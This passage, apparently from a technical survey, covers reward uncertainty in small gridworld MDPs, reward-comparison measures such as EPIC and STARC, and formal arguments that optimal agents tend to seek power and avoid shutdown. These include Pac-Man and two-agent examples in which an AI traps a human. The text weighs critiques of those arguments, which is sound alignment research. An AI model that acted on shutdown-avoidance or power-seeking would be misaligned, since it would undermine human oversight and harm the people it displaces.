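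Each of these cones is convex, so a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for any weighted average of them. The same need not hold for a single action, because several policies can share it. In the earlier example, "go right" covers two policies with separate cones, one for exit B and one for exit C. Going right is therefore optimal for both (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1), but their average, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), lies between those cones, in the cone for exit A. This is why an agent that could not tell which function was true did better to go left.

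With m actions in each of n states there are mⁿ policies, so listing all the cones is possible only in tiny environments. A hundred cells with four moves give more than 10⁶⁰ policies. Many can be ignored because other policies always do at least as well. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than all others for some reward function and discount factor, and they need to consider only those. On the three-exit grid, comparing five weighted sums per draw can replace value iteration.

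### The grid under four priors

Suppose first that a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Exit A is best when both b and c are below a/γ. For a given a up to γ this has probability (a/γ)², and for a above γ it is certain. Averaging over a gives

P(A is best) = ∫₀^γ (a/γ)² da + (1 − γ) = γ/3 + 1 − γ = 1 − 2γ/3.

With γ = 0.9 this is 0.40, and B and C have 0.30 each by symmetry. Of the other priors in the table, one rewards a single exit chosen at random, another extends the uniform range to negative rewards, and the third gives B and C the same uniform reward.

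| Prior | A | B | C | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| One rewarded exit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Independent, uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.3125 | 0.28125 | 0.28125 | 0.125 |
| Uniform on [0, 1], B and C share one reward | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

A has the advantage in the top row only because it is a step closer. At γ = 0.5 its share would be 0.67. When only one exit is rewarded, distance makes no difference, because the agent gains nothing by going to a closer exit with zero reward. The shares in that case stay at one third for any positive discount factor.

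When rewards can be negative, every exit has a negative reward in one draw in eight, and the agent enters none of them. It enters A in a fraction 1/2 − 5γ/24 of all draws, which is 0.3125 at γ = 0.9. B and C split the remaining draws in which it enters an exit.

The shared reward changes the prediction the most. When B and C always have the same reward, the two rooms beyond the junction no longer give the agent two chances of a high reward. Exit A is then best whenever a is above 0.9 times the common reward, which happens with probability 1 − γ/2, or 0.55. An observer with this prior would therefore predict that the agent goes left, while an observer with any of the other three priors would predict that it goes right.

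The same calculation shows the effect of splitting exit C into two rooms with different wallpaper, the worry raised earlier. The share of A falls from 0.40 to 1 − 3γ/4, or 0.325, if the two rooms have independent rewards, but stays at 0.40 if they always have the same reward.

### Ties and near-ties

The last row of the table adds up to 1.45 because B and C tie in 45 per cent of draws and both get full credit under Turner and colleagues' definition. Splitting the credit evenly would instead give 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. A program should not keep only the first optimal action it finds, as many routines for locating a maximum do. Here, that would give 0.45 for B and zero for C just because B comes earlier in the list.

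When the prior is continuous and unrestricted, exact ties have probability zero because they occur only on the boundaries between cones. Ties with positive probability come from the structure of the problem, such as when two exits share a reward or two policies differ only in states that don't affect the outcome. If A is the only rewarded exit, every action at J has value zero, so three complete policies tie, although all of them go left and never reach J. A comparison of behaviour from S should therefore ignore choices in states that the policy never visits.

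Rounding errors complicate this, because the solver may return slightly different values for two actions that are equally good. The usual remedy is to treat actions as tied if their values differ by less than a tolerance, which should be larger than the solver's error. On the grid with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the normalised values of left and right are within 0.0005 in about one draw per thousand, so a small tolerance hardly affects the shares.

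Near-ties also explain how a tiny change in reward can produce a very different policy. In the earlier draw (0.5, 0.55, 0.2), exit A beat exit B by only 0.005. Raising b to 0.56 makes B worth 0.504, so an optimal agent now spends its whole future in B instead of A, but the best achievable value rises by only 0.004. The optimal value is the largest of several linear functions of the reward, so it changes continuously, with kinks where the optimal policy can switch abruptly.

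The jump changes behaviour a great deal but value only slightly. If two reward functions differ by at most ε in every state, the value of any policy differs by at most ε/(1−γ) between them. A policy that is optimal for one therefore falls short of the optimum for the other by at most 2ε/(1−γ). This is reassuring for someone who wants to know how well an agent will do, but less so for someone who needs to know where it will be.

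### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policies are optimal, so sampled reward functions that differ only by such changes shouldn't count as different objectives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) catalogues these changes.

Positive scaling, such as doubling every reward, is the simplest: (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and (5, 9, 2) express the same preferences.

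Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. With γ = 0.9, and Φ equal to 1 at J and zero elsewhere on the three-exit grid, the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for entering the junction and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. If it leaves one step after entering, the discounted penalty is 0.9, which cancels the bonus. If it stays at J forever, it gets a penalty of 0.1 per step, and these penalties also total 0.9 when discounted to the step when it entered. Adding a constant 1 to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −10 everywhere.

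Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping their average fixed. Rewards for impossible transitions can also change freely, since they don't affect the average. Unlike shaping, redistribution is harmless only for particular transition probabilities. The earlier rewards of 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, have the same average only while the two outcomes are equally likely. If the 2-point outcome becomes 90 per cent likely, the averages become 1 and 1.8. The *Invariance* paper proves more generally that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, redistribution under the old probabilities can give the average reward any value under the new ones.

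*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem that these three changes, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies in a given environment. Much larger changes are possible if only the best policy has to stay the same. One can construct such a change by choosing any new value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the previously optimal actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short.

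Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. When the rewards (a, b, c) for exits A, B and C are (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), the best plan is to go to A, and the best choice at J would be C. Lowering c to 0.4 changes neither choice. Before the change, going to C is worth 0.54, slightly more than the 0.535 from a policy that flips a coin at S between going to A and going to B. After the change, going to C is worth only 0.36, which is less than the coin-flip policy.

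Preserving the order of the rewards doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. Squaring positive rewards keeps them in the same order, but with rewards of (0.5, 0.55, 0.2) it changes the best exit from A to B, because the squared rewards are worth 0.25 at A and about 0.27 at B after the detour.

These equivalences remove most of the apparent variety among reward functions. With 100 states and four actions, a reward on transitions consists of 40,000 numbers. By the count in *STARC*, removing shaping and redistribution leaves only 300 dimensions, and removing scaling leaves 299. On the three-exit grid with S and J fixed at zero, scaling is the only one of the three changes that can make two different draws equivalent.

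### Measuring how much the policies vary

The most direct measure is each action's optimality probability in each state, which shows where uncertainty about the reward affects behaviour. Under the uniform [0, 1] prior, left is optimal at S with probability 0.40 and right with probability 0.60, while at J exits B and C are each optimal with probability 0.50. In states where one action's probability is near 1, an observer can predict what the agent will do without knowing its reward.

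Entropy summarises a list of shares in one number, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero if the same outcome is always optimal and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. For the choice of exit, the uniform [0, 1] prior gives 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three outcomes. Extending the range to [−1, 1] adds a fourth outcome and gives 1.93 bits. When B and C share a reward, the entropy depends on how ties are counted. It is 0.99 bits if the rooms beyond the junction count as one outcome and 1.44 bits if their share is split evenly. Entropy also doesn't measure how different the outcomes are, so two almost identical routes add as much to it as two opposite ones.

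Counting the distinct optimal policies is even simpler and is useful on small problems. On the grid, under the uniform [0, 1] prior, the number of destinations reaches three after a few draws and stays there. In large environments, the number of distinct policies tends to keep rising with the sample size, and many of the new policies may differ from earlier ones in only one rarely visited state.

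Visit distributions allow a finer comparison. After each is multiplied by (1−γ) so that its entries add up to 1, the distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their distributions. It is 0 if the policies have the same visit distribution and 1 if they have no states in common. Going to A and going to B are 0.90 apart, since they share only the first step at S. Going to B and going to C are 0.81 apart, because they also share the junction. The optimal policies for two independent draws from the uniform [0, 1] prior are 0.58 apart on average. The distance doesn't depend on how close rooms are to each other, so a neighbouring room counts as just as different as one across the building.

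Cross-regret measures how much the differences matter, which none of the measures above do. To compute it, we take the optimal policy for one sampled reward function, evaluate it under another, and subtract the result from the best value achievable under that second function. For example, one reward function might be (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), which favours exit B, and another might be (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), which favours exit A.

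| Reward function | Value of going to A | Value of going to B | Regret of the wrong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The two regrets differ because some mistakes lose more reward than others. An agent that goes to B when (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) is true loses 0.53 out of a possible 0.80, while one that goes to A when (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) is true loses 0.31 out of a possible 0.81.

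For 1,000 draws, the table of cross-regrets has a million entries, but filling it in takes only the 1,000 solutions already found and a weighted sum for each entry. On the grid with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret over pairs of independent draws is 0.2325, and the average best value is 0.7025 (Turner and colleagues build their POWER measure on this kind of average). Acting on one randomly drawn objective when another is true therefore loses, on average, about a third of the best achievable value.

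Cross-regret rightly gives near-ties little weight. For the reward functions (0.5, 0.55, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.56, 0.2), the optimal visit distributions are 0.90 apart, the largest distance between any two exits on this grid, but the regrets are only 0.005 and 0.004.

### Comparing the reward functions directly

All of these measures require solving the MDP first, and they apply only to the environment in which it was solved. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, make both criticisms of the common practice of judging a learned reward by training a policy on it. Training takes a lot of computation and may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. A bad reward can also produce good behaviour in the training environment. If a user prefers A to B to C and the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B, both choose A, and the mistake affects the agent's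 choice only when A is unreachable.

Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are now random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions that the modeller chooses. In effect it subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, so any shaping bonus cancels out. The last term removes constant shifts. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into the distance √((1−ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

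Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a 3×3 gridworld. One penalises leaving a path, and the other puts a cliff beside it. If moves always succeed, both have the same optimal policy. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for the cliff reward is to accept a small penalty and keep away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the functions is 0.27, but comparing their optimal policies without slipping would show no difference.

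They also prove that cross-regret, the regret of using the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function, is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1−γ). Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies use. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as D goes to zero, but it is very loose. With five states, three actions each and uniform coverage, K can be 75, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is then 12,000‖R‖₂D. For rewards between 0 and 1, this would rule out little unless D were around a thousandth or less.

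The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and several methods learn the reward from artificial data. A model trained on reward labels and one trained on comparisons had distances of 0.026 and 0.057 from the true reward. Agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, with returns of about −5.5 against −5.2. Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced rewards at distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and agents trained on those had returns of about −27 and −31. The models closer to the true reward also led to higher returns when the experimenters moved the wall.

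Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make the method fail. It matched the true reward except for a decoy goal in a part of the maze that random movement seldom reaches. With random movement as the coverage distribution, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, although agents trained on it did terribly. Adding an expert's movements to the coverage distribution raised the distance to 0.40.

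EPIC ignores which transitions are possible, because impossible ones may become possible in deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is then evaluated on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are unreliable. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues add that a small EPIC distance therefore doesn't guarantee low regret relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. Two reward functions can assign the same huge rewards to impossible transitions but different rewards to everything the agent can do. They would be highly correlated, yet the optimal policy for one could be the worst policy under the other.

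Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, takes the environment into account. Its first step removes both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

which is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The next step divides the result by its size, which removes scaling. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised functions. (STARC is a family of measures because one can choose the sizes and distances in several ways.)

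Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also use it to give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. If one policy scores higher than another under the learned reward, switching to it loses at most a constant times the distance, with the loss measured under the true reward as a fraction of the range from the worst policy to the best. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. STARC gives this guarantee for one environment at a time, so it is consistent with the earlier argument by Gleave and colleagues that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. Their reason was that regret is always zero where actions have no effect.

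In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random 32-state environments, EPIC's correlation with the regret between optimal policies was 0.778. The corresponding version of STARC reached 0.856, and a version with a different choice of size and distance reached 0.873. Distances estimated from samples are less dependable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because noise can only add to a sum of absolute values. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they may be good enough for ranking.

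Any STARC measure agrees, up to constant factors, with the angle between two reward vectors after removing the parts that cannot affect how policies are ranked. On the three-exit grid with rewards on states, the only such part is a constant shift, so we subtract the average reward of the five cells from each cell's reward and measure the angle between the resulting lists.

| Pair of reward functions (a, b, c) | Distance between optimal visits | Cross-regrets | Angle |
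|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.53 and 0.31 | 63° |
| (0.5, 0.55, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.56, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.005 and 0.004 | 0.7° |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 34° |

The angle also distinguishes the earlier pair of reward lists, in which every cell has a reward of 1 except exit A, which has 1.01 in one list and 0.99 in the other. Subtracting each list's average leaves them 180° apart.

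In the bottom row of the table, the optimal policies for both reward functions take the agent to A, so neither policy has any regret from S. The angle is still positive because the functions differ on B and C. If someone locks A, the optimal policies lead to different rooms, and each has a normalised regret of 0.27 under the other's reward function.

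## What most reward functions have in common

On the three-exit grid, an agent heading for exit B makes the same first move as one heading for exit C, because both have to go through the junction. Turner and colleagues argue that such agreement is common, and that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 had already argued informally that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful for pursuing them, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics replied that the thesis comes from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute by working out what optimal policies usually look like in an MDP, without assuming anything about psychology.

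### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent can do from there under one reward function. Averaging over a distribution of reward functions gives the measure they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under the sampled reward function R, and E is the average over the distribution. The subtraction and the scaling factor are the normalisation used for the three-exit grid from the start.

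Suppose the exit rewards a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in exit A can only stay there, so V*(A) = a/(1−γ). Subtracting a leaves γa/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives a. The average of a is 1/2, so exit A has a POWER of 1/2.

An agent at J enters the better of the two remaining exits one step later, so V*(J) = γ max(b, c)/(1−γ). There is no reward at J to subtract, and scaling leaves max(b, c). The larger of two uniform numbers is below x with probability x², so its density is 2x and its average is

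∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

The junction therefore has more POWER than exit A at every discount factor. The best of n independent uniform rewards averages n/(n+1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

Access to another state also adds less POWER if the agent can't stay there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can remain in its current state or visit a second one, from which it must return immediately. The POWER of the current state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Even when the second state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step.

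POWER assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every goal, which can give strange results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to call someone powerful just because that policy exists. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the policies an agent would actually find.

### Swapping the rewards

Like optimality probability, POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues count permutations so that they can make a claim about "most" reward functions without choosing one distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. The resulting functions form its orbit.

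If we ignore discounting for now, the detour through J doesn't reduce the return. Suppose we permute only the exit rewards. If (a, b, c) = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), going left is best. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives (0.8, 0.9, 0.7), which makes going right best. This swap turns every function that favours left into one that favours right, because it moves the highest reward to B. It never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions in the orbit favour right as favour left.

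The reverse argument fails because when C has the highest reward, the agent still goes right after swapping A and B. Of the six arrangements of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, going left is optimal in two and going right is optimal in four.

The general theorem compares two actions in the same state. Each action leads to a set of possible visit distributions. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger. The agent must also be unable to reach the states that follow these actions without taking one of them. Under these conditions, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the action with the larger set as favour the other. The result holds for any discount factor.

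"At least as many" can mean an even split, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a large majority. It also applies to distributions over reward functions, in which case the whole distribution is permuted. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting changes nothing, so the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal as the one with fewer.

### Why discounting matters

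A copy has to match step for step, which is a strict condition. On the grid at γ = 0.9, going left gives 9 discounted visits to exit A, while going right gives at most 8.1 to exit B, so swapping the labels of A and B doesn't make them match. If exit rewards are drawn uniformly, going right is optimal with probability 2γ/3, which is more than one half only if γ is above 0.75.

At γ = 0.7, left is optimal in 53 per cent of draws, even though right still leads to the state with more POWER. This can happen because POWER leaves out the reward for arriving in a state, and the agent gets a reward on arriving at A but none at J. Turner and colleagues construct a similar case with no discounting. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. So it isn't true by definition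 that optimal policies seek POWER.

The theorem does cover the grid at every discount factor if all five cells can have rewards. Waiting at J forever is then an exact copy of staying in A forever. For example, there are 60 ways to assign the rewards 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0 to the five cells. At γ = 0.7, right is optimal in 24 of them, left in 18 and waiting at S in 18. But left is optimal in all six arrangements that put the zeros at S and J, so a modeller who knows that those two cells have no reward should predict left, even though right is optimal more often across all 60.

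Most environments contain few exact copies, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that maximise average reward per step, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on where it spends its time in the long run. If one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of a second set, at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour the first set as favour the second, provided that the destinations in these two sets share no states with any other destinations worth choosing.

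The claim about shutdown rests on this result. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead stay indefinitely in any of several other states, most reward functions make one of those better than shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where an immediate collision with a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possible destinations. Most reward functions favour surviving the next move, including those unrelated to the game's score.

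The average-reward theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be when an agent does discount. On the grid with exit rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, going right isn't optimal under any of the six arrangements until γ exceeds 0.78, and γ must exceed 0.89 before it is optimal under four of them. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, but leave to future work whether optimality probability does too. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

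### POWER on larger grids

In 2022, experimenters computed POWER on a 3×3 grid, a 31-cell maze and an irregular 220-cell grid. They drew each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, solved each sampled problem by value iteration and averaged the results. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was.

At γ = 0.01, the agent had the most POWER at the maze's junctions and the least at its dead ends. The formula for the best of n rewards explains this, because only the next step matters at such a low γ. Counting the option to stay, the agent can reach two cells from a dead end, three from a corridor and four from a three-way junction, so its POWER there is about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. On the 3×3 grid, its POWER is about 0.75 in a corner, 0.80 on an edge and 0.83 in the centre.

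As the experimenters raised γ to 0.99, the highest values became concentrated in a few central cells, from which the agent could reach the rest of the grid quickly. They found the same pattern on the 220-cell grid. For a far-sighted agent, a short average distance to all the other cells matters more than being at a local crossroads.

This concentration is relative, however, because the experimenters rescaled the colours on their maps for each discount factor, and the actual differences between cells shrink as γ rises. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ for rewards between 0 and 1. The centre and a corner of the 3×3 grid are two steps apart, so their POWER can differ by at most 0.02 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.01, it differs by about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 0.9 in all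 nine cells. A far-sighted agent loses little by starting in a corner if it can always walk back, but an agent that enters exit A on the three-exit grid can never reach the other exits.

### Two agents on one grid

The experimenters also put two agents on the same grid, representing a human and a powerful AI. They computed the human's best policy for each sampled reward function while the AI moved at random. They then froze each policy and computed the AI's best response to it. The human's POWER was the average value of its frozen policies alongside the optimised AI, and the AI's POWER was the average value of its best responses.

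When both agents always had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every joint position. When their reward functions were independent, the correlation between the two agents' POWER on the 3×3 grid was about −0.5. The human had less POWER when the AI was in the centre, while the human's position hardly affected the AI's POWER. The experimenters then mixed identical and independent reward functions in different proportions. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2.

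Those agents could pass through each other. In the maze, the experimenters also tried a rule that stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, since both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, but worse for far-sighted ones. The AI then had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

The trapping result shows a plausible way for unrelated goals to lead to conflict. The −0.5 is harder to interpret because each reward depended on both agents' positions, so the AI changed the human's reward by moving, even when it couldn't get in the way. If the human's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's position would not have affected the human's POWER in that experiment. The human also had no chance to adapt to the AI, and the experimenters described their evidence as a set of examples.

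### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swapping argument doesn't require optimal agents. It applies to decision procedures that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and select outcomes with some probability. A procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a large one if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. If n permutations do this and no two ever produce the same setting, then among any group of settings that are permutations of one another, those that favour the large set outnumber those that favour the small set by at least n to one.

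Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to them. Death has the highest utility in two of these and a fruit has the highest in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four. An agent that ignores the utilities and chooses at random survives with probability 2/3. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its parameters are.

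The predictions also depend on what the permutations rearrange. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player starts with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it takes the ladder. If a procedure is retargetable over actions, most settings favour one of the other four. If it is retargetable over final outcomes, most settings favour the ladder, because far more outcomes lie beyond it. The same counting method gives opposite predictions, so the modeller has to know whether the agent's goals concern actions or their consequences.

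Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic reward, in which each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end has a fixed value. The player can get only a key in the first room, but it can get a sword by exploring three more rooms. If the values are positive and all different, a competent agent stays in the first room only when keys are worth more than swords. Swapping those two values makes it leave. The argument still works, but it now guarantees only a one-to-one ratio of reward functions that make the agent leave to those that make it stay. With arbitrary rewards for every possible final screen, the guaranteed ratio was roughly the number of screens outside the first room divided by the number inside, which is very large.

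Retargetability also depends on the learning algorithm. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, fails to leave the first room, so changing the item values cannot redirect it. Go-Explore, which was designed to explore such games, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable and will therefore train agents that tend to seek power. That seems reasonable for algorithms that people want to use on many tasks, but their evidence is a handful of worked examples.

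### From counting functions to predicting agents

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that none of these theorems gives the probability that a real agent will have a particular reward function. When they say "most", they weight every function in an orbit equally, although some may be much more likely to occur than others, and designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

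Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 each and two in another room at 1 each. This agent will shut itself down. Many permutations of its values would make it stay on, but the agent maximises only the values it has. Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to make the number of such permutations relevant is to claim that slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of them. This is an empirical claim, and it isn't obvious that small changes in training would swap the values of arbitrary pairs of states.

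One defence of equal weights is that they represent ignorance. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to treat one outcome differently from another. The distribution should therefore be symmetric, so that every permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original. This is a sensible starting point for an observer with no information, but most observers of a trained system have some. The defence also depends on what one counts as an outcome.

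Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much this matters. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, each involving something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike. If an agent would value all of Dreamland about as much as one shutdown state, we can infer little from the number of states about whether it will avoid shutdown.

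Splitting exit C into two similar rooms caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose we instead replace exit A with an empty lobby leading to ten identical bedrooms, so that all twelve rooms are two steps from S. With independent rewards, left is optimal in ten draws out of twelve, compared with 40 per cent for the original exit at γ = 0.9. If the ten bedrooms always have the same reward, left is optimal in only one draw in three. This is a strong objection to counting permutations of states. It is a weaker objection to the direct argument that being switched off rules out many things people and machines actually want.

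Rewards based on features weaken the symmetry in a similar way. If warmth and light determine the exit rewards, as in the earlier example, exit C is never the only best destination, and the second room beyond the junction gives the agent no advantage. With independent uniform weights for the two features, going right is optimal in half of all draws, instead of two-thirds, as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, it is optimal in 45 per cent of draws, the same as when B and C shared one reward.

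Training raises a further problem because it selects goals instead of drawing them at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this in the theory. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" belong to the set, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

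They then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and assume that it can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards in the new states have no effect on behaviour in training, so permuting them always gives another training-compatible function. They also assume that rewards are non-negative and that the shutdown state gives its reward only once. If shutdown is optimal under some function, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes shutdown suboptimal, provided that the expected discounted number of visits to that state is more than one. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the functions in each orbit, or at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

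Assuming that shutdown gives its reward only once changes the result a lot. If exit A on the three-exit grid gave its reward once, moving right would be optimal in 99.6 per cent of draws at γ = 0.9, compared with 60 per cent when A gives its reward at every step. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state keeps giving its reward forever.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks uniformly from the compatible goals, which the critics dispute. Their proof lets the rewards in new states take any values, as if training had taught the agent nothing about them. But the two goals in their CoinRun example are about coins and the ends of levels, which are features that also appear in new states. If agents learn goals of that kind, training wouldn't produce most of the permuted goals in the proof. The paper does show that good behaviour in training is not enough by itself to rule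 out goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad thinks training will select much better goals as systems improve. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model rejected the idea on moral grounds. This suggests that a language model can interpret a crude instruction sensibly, but a conversation doesn't test what the model would do as an agent with the means to act.

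Even if most plausible goals did favour keeping options open, agents might not take drastic steps to do so. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems compare actions by their total reward, so an agent's concern for other people would already be part of its reward function. Counting permutations cannot settle whether most of the relevant functions include enough of this concern to rule out drastic steps.

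The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a partly similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). As Tarsney summarises his view, some goals are convergent, but seeking power isn't one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that agents may tend to preserve options but argues that disempowering people could remove some, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that a bias towards having options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

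Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He replaces MDPs with decision trees, in which an agent can assign any utilities to the final outcomes, so his results don't depend on discounting or on adding up rewards over time. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting but often can't be used to rank an agent's options. This can happen in the example with the exits. Suppose there is no discounting and going right sends the agent to B or C at random. If exactly one exit is worth 1 and the others nothing, right is better in two of the three arrangements. If two exits are worth 1 and the third nothing, left is better in two of the three. An observer who doesn't know which kind of goal is more likely can't predict the choice. Tarsney argues that predictions improve when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

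*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent reply, tries to avoid using a distribution over goals. It derives the direction of an agent's incentive regarding human override from premises about the agent's persistence, so Gallow's criticism of how one specifies the distribution doesn't apply to it. But its argument depends on those premises instead. The paper also concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

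## Inferring a distribution over rewards from behaviour

After watching an agent act, an observer no longer has to give every permutation of its goals equal weight. Some reward functions make the observed actions more likely than others do, so the observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a posterior distribution over reward functions. Researchers call this Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL).

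### Bayes' rule and the rationality parameter

Let D be the demonstrations, a list of states with the action that the demonstrator took in each. The posterior probability of a reward function R is

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D),

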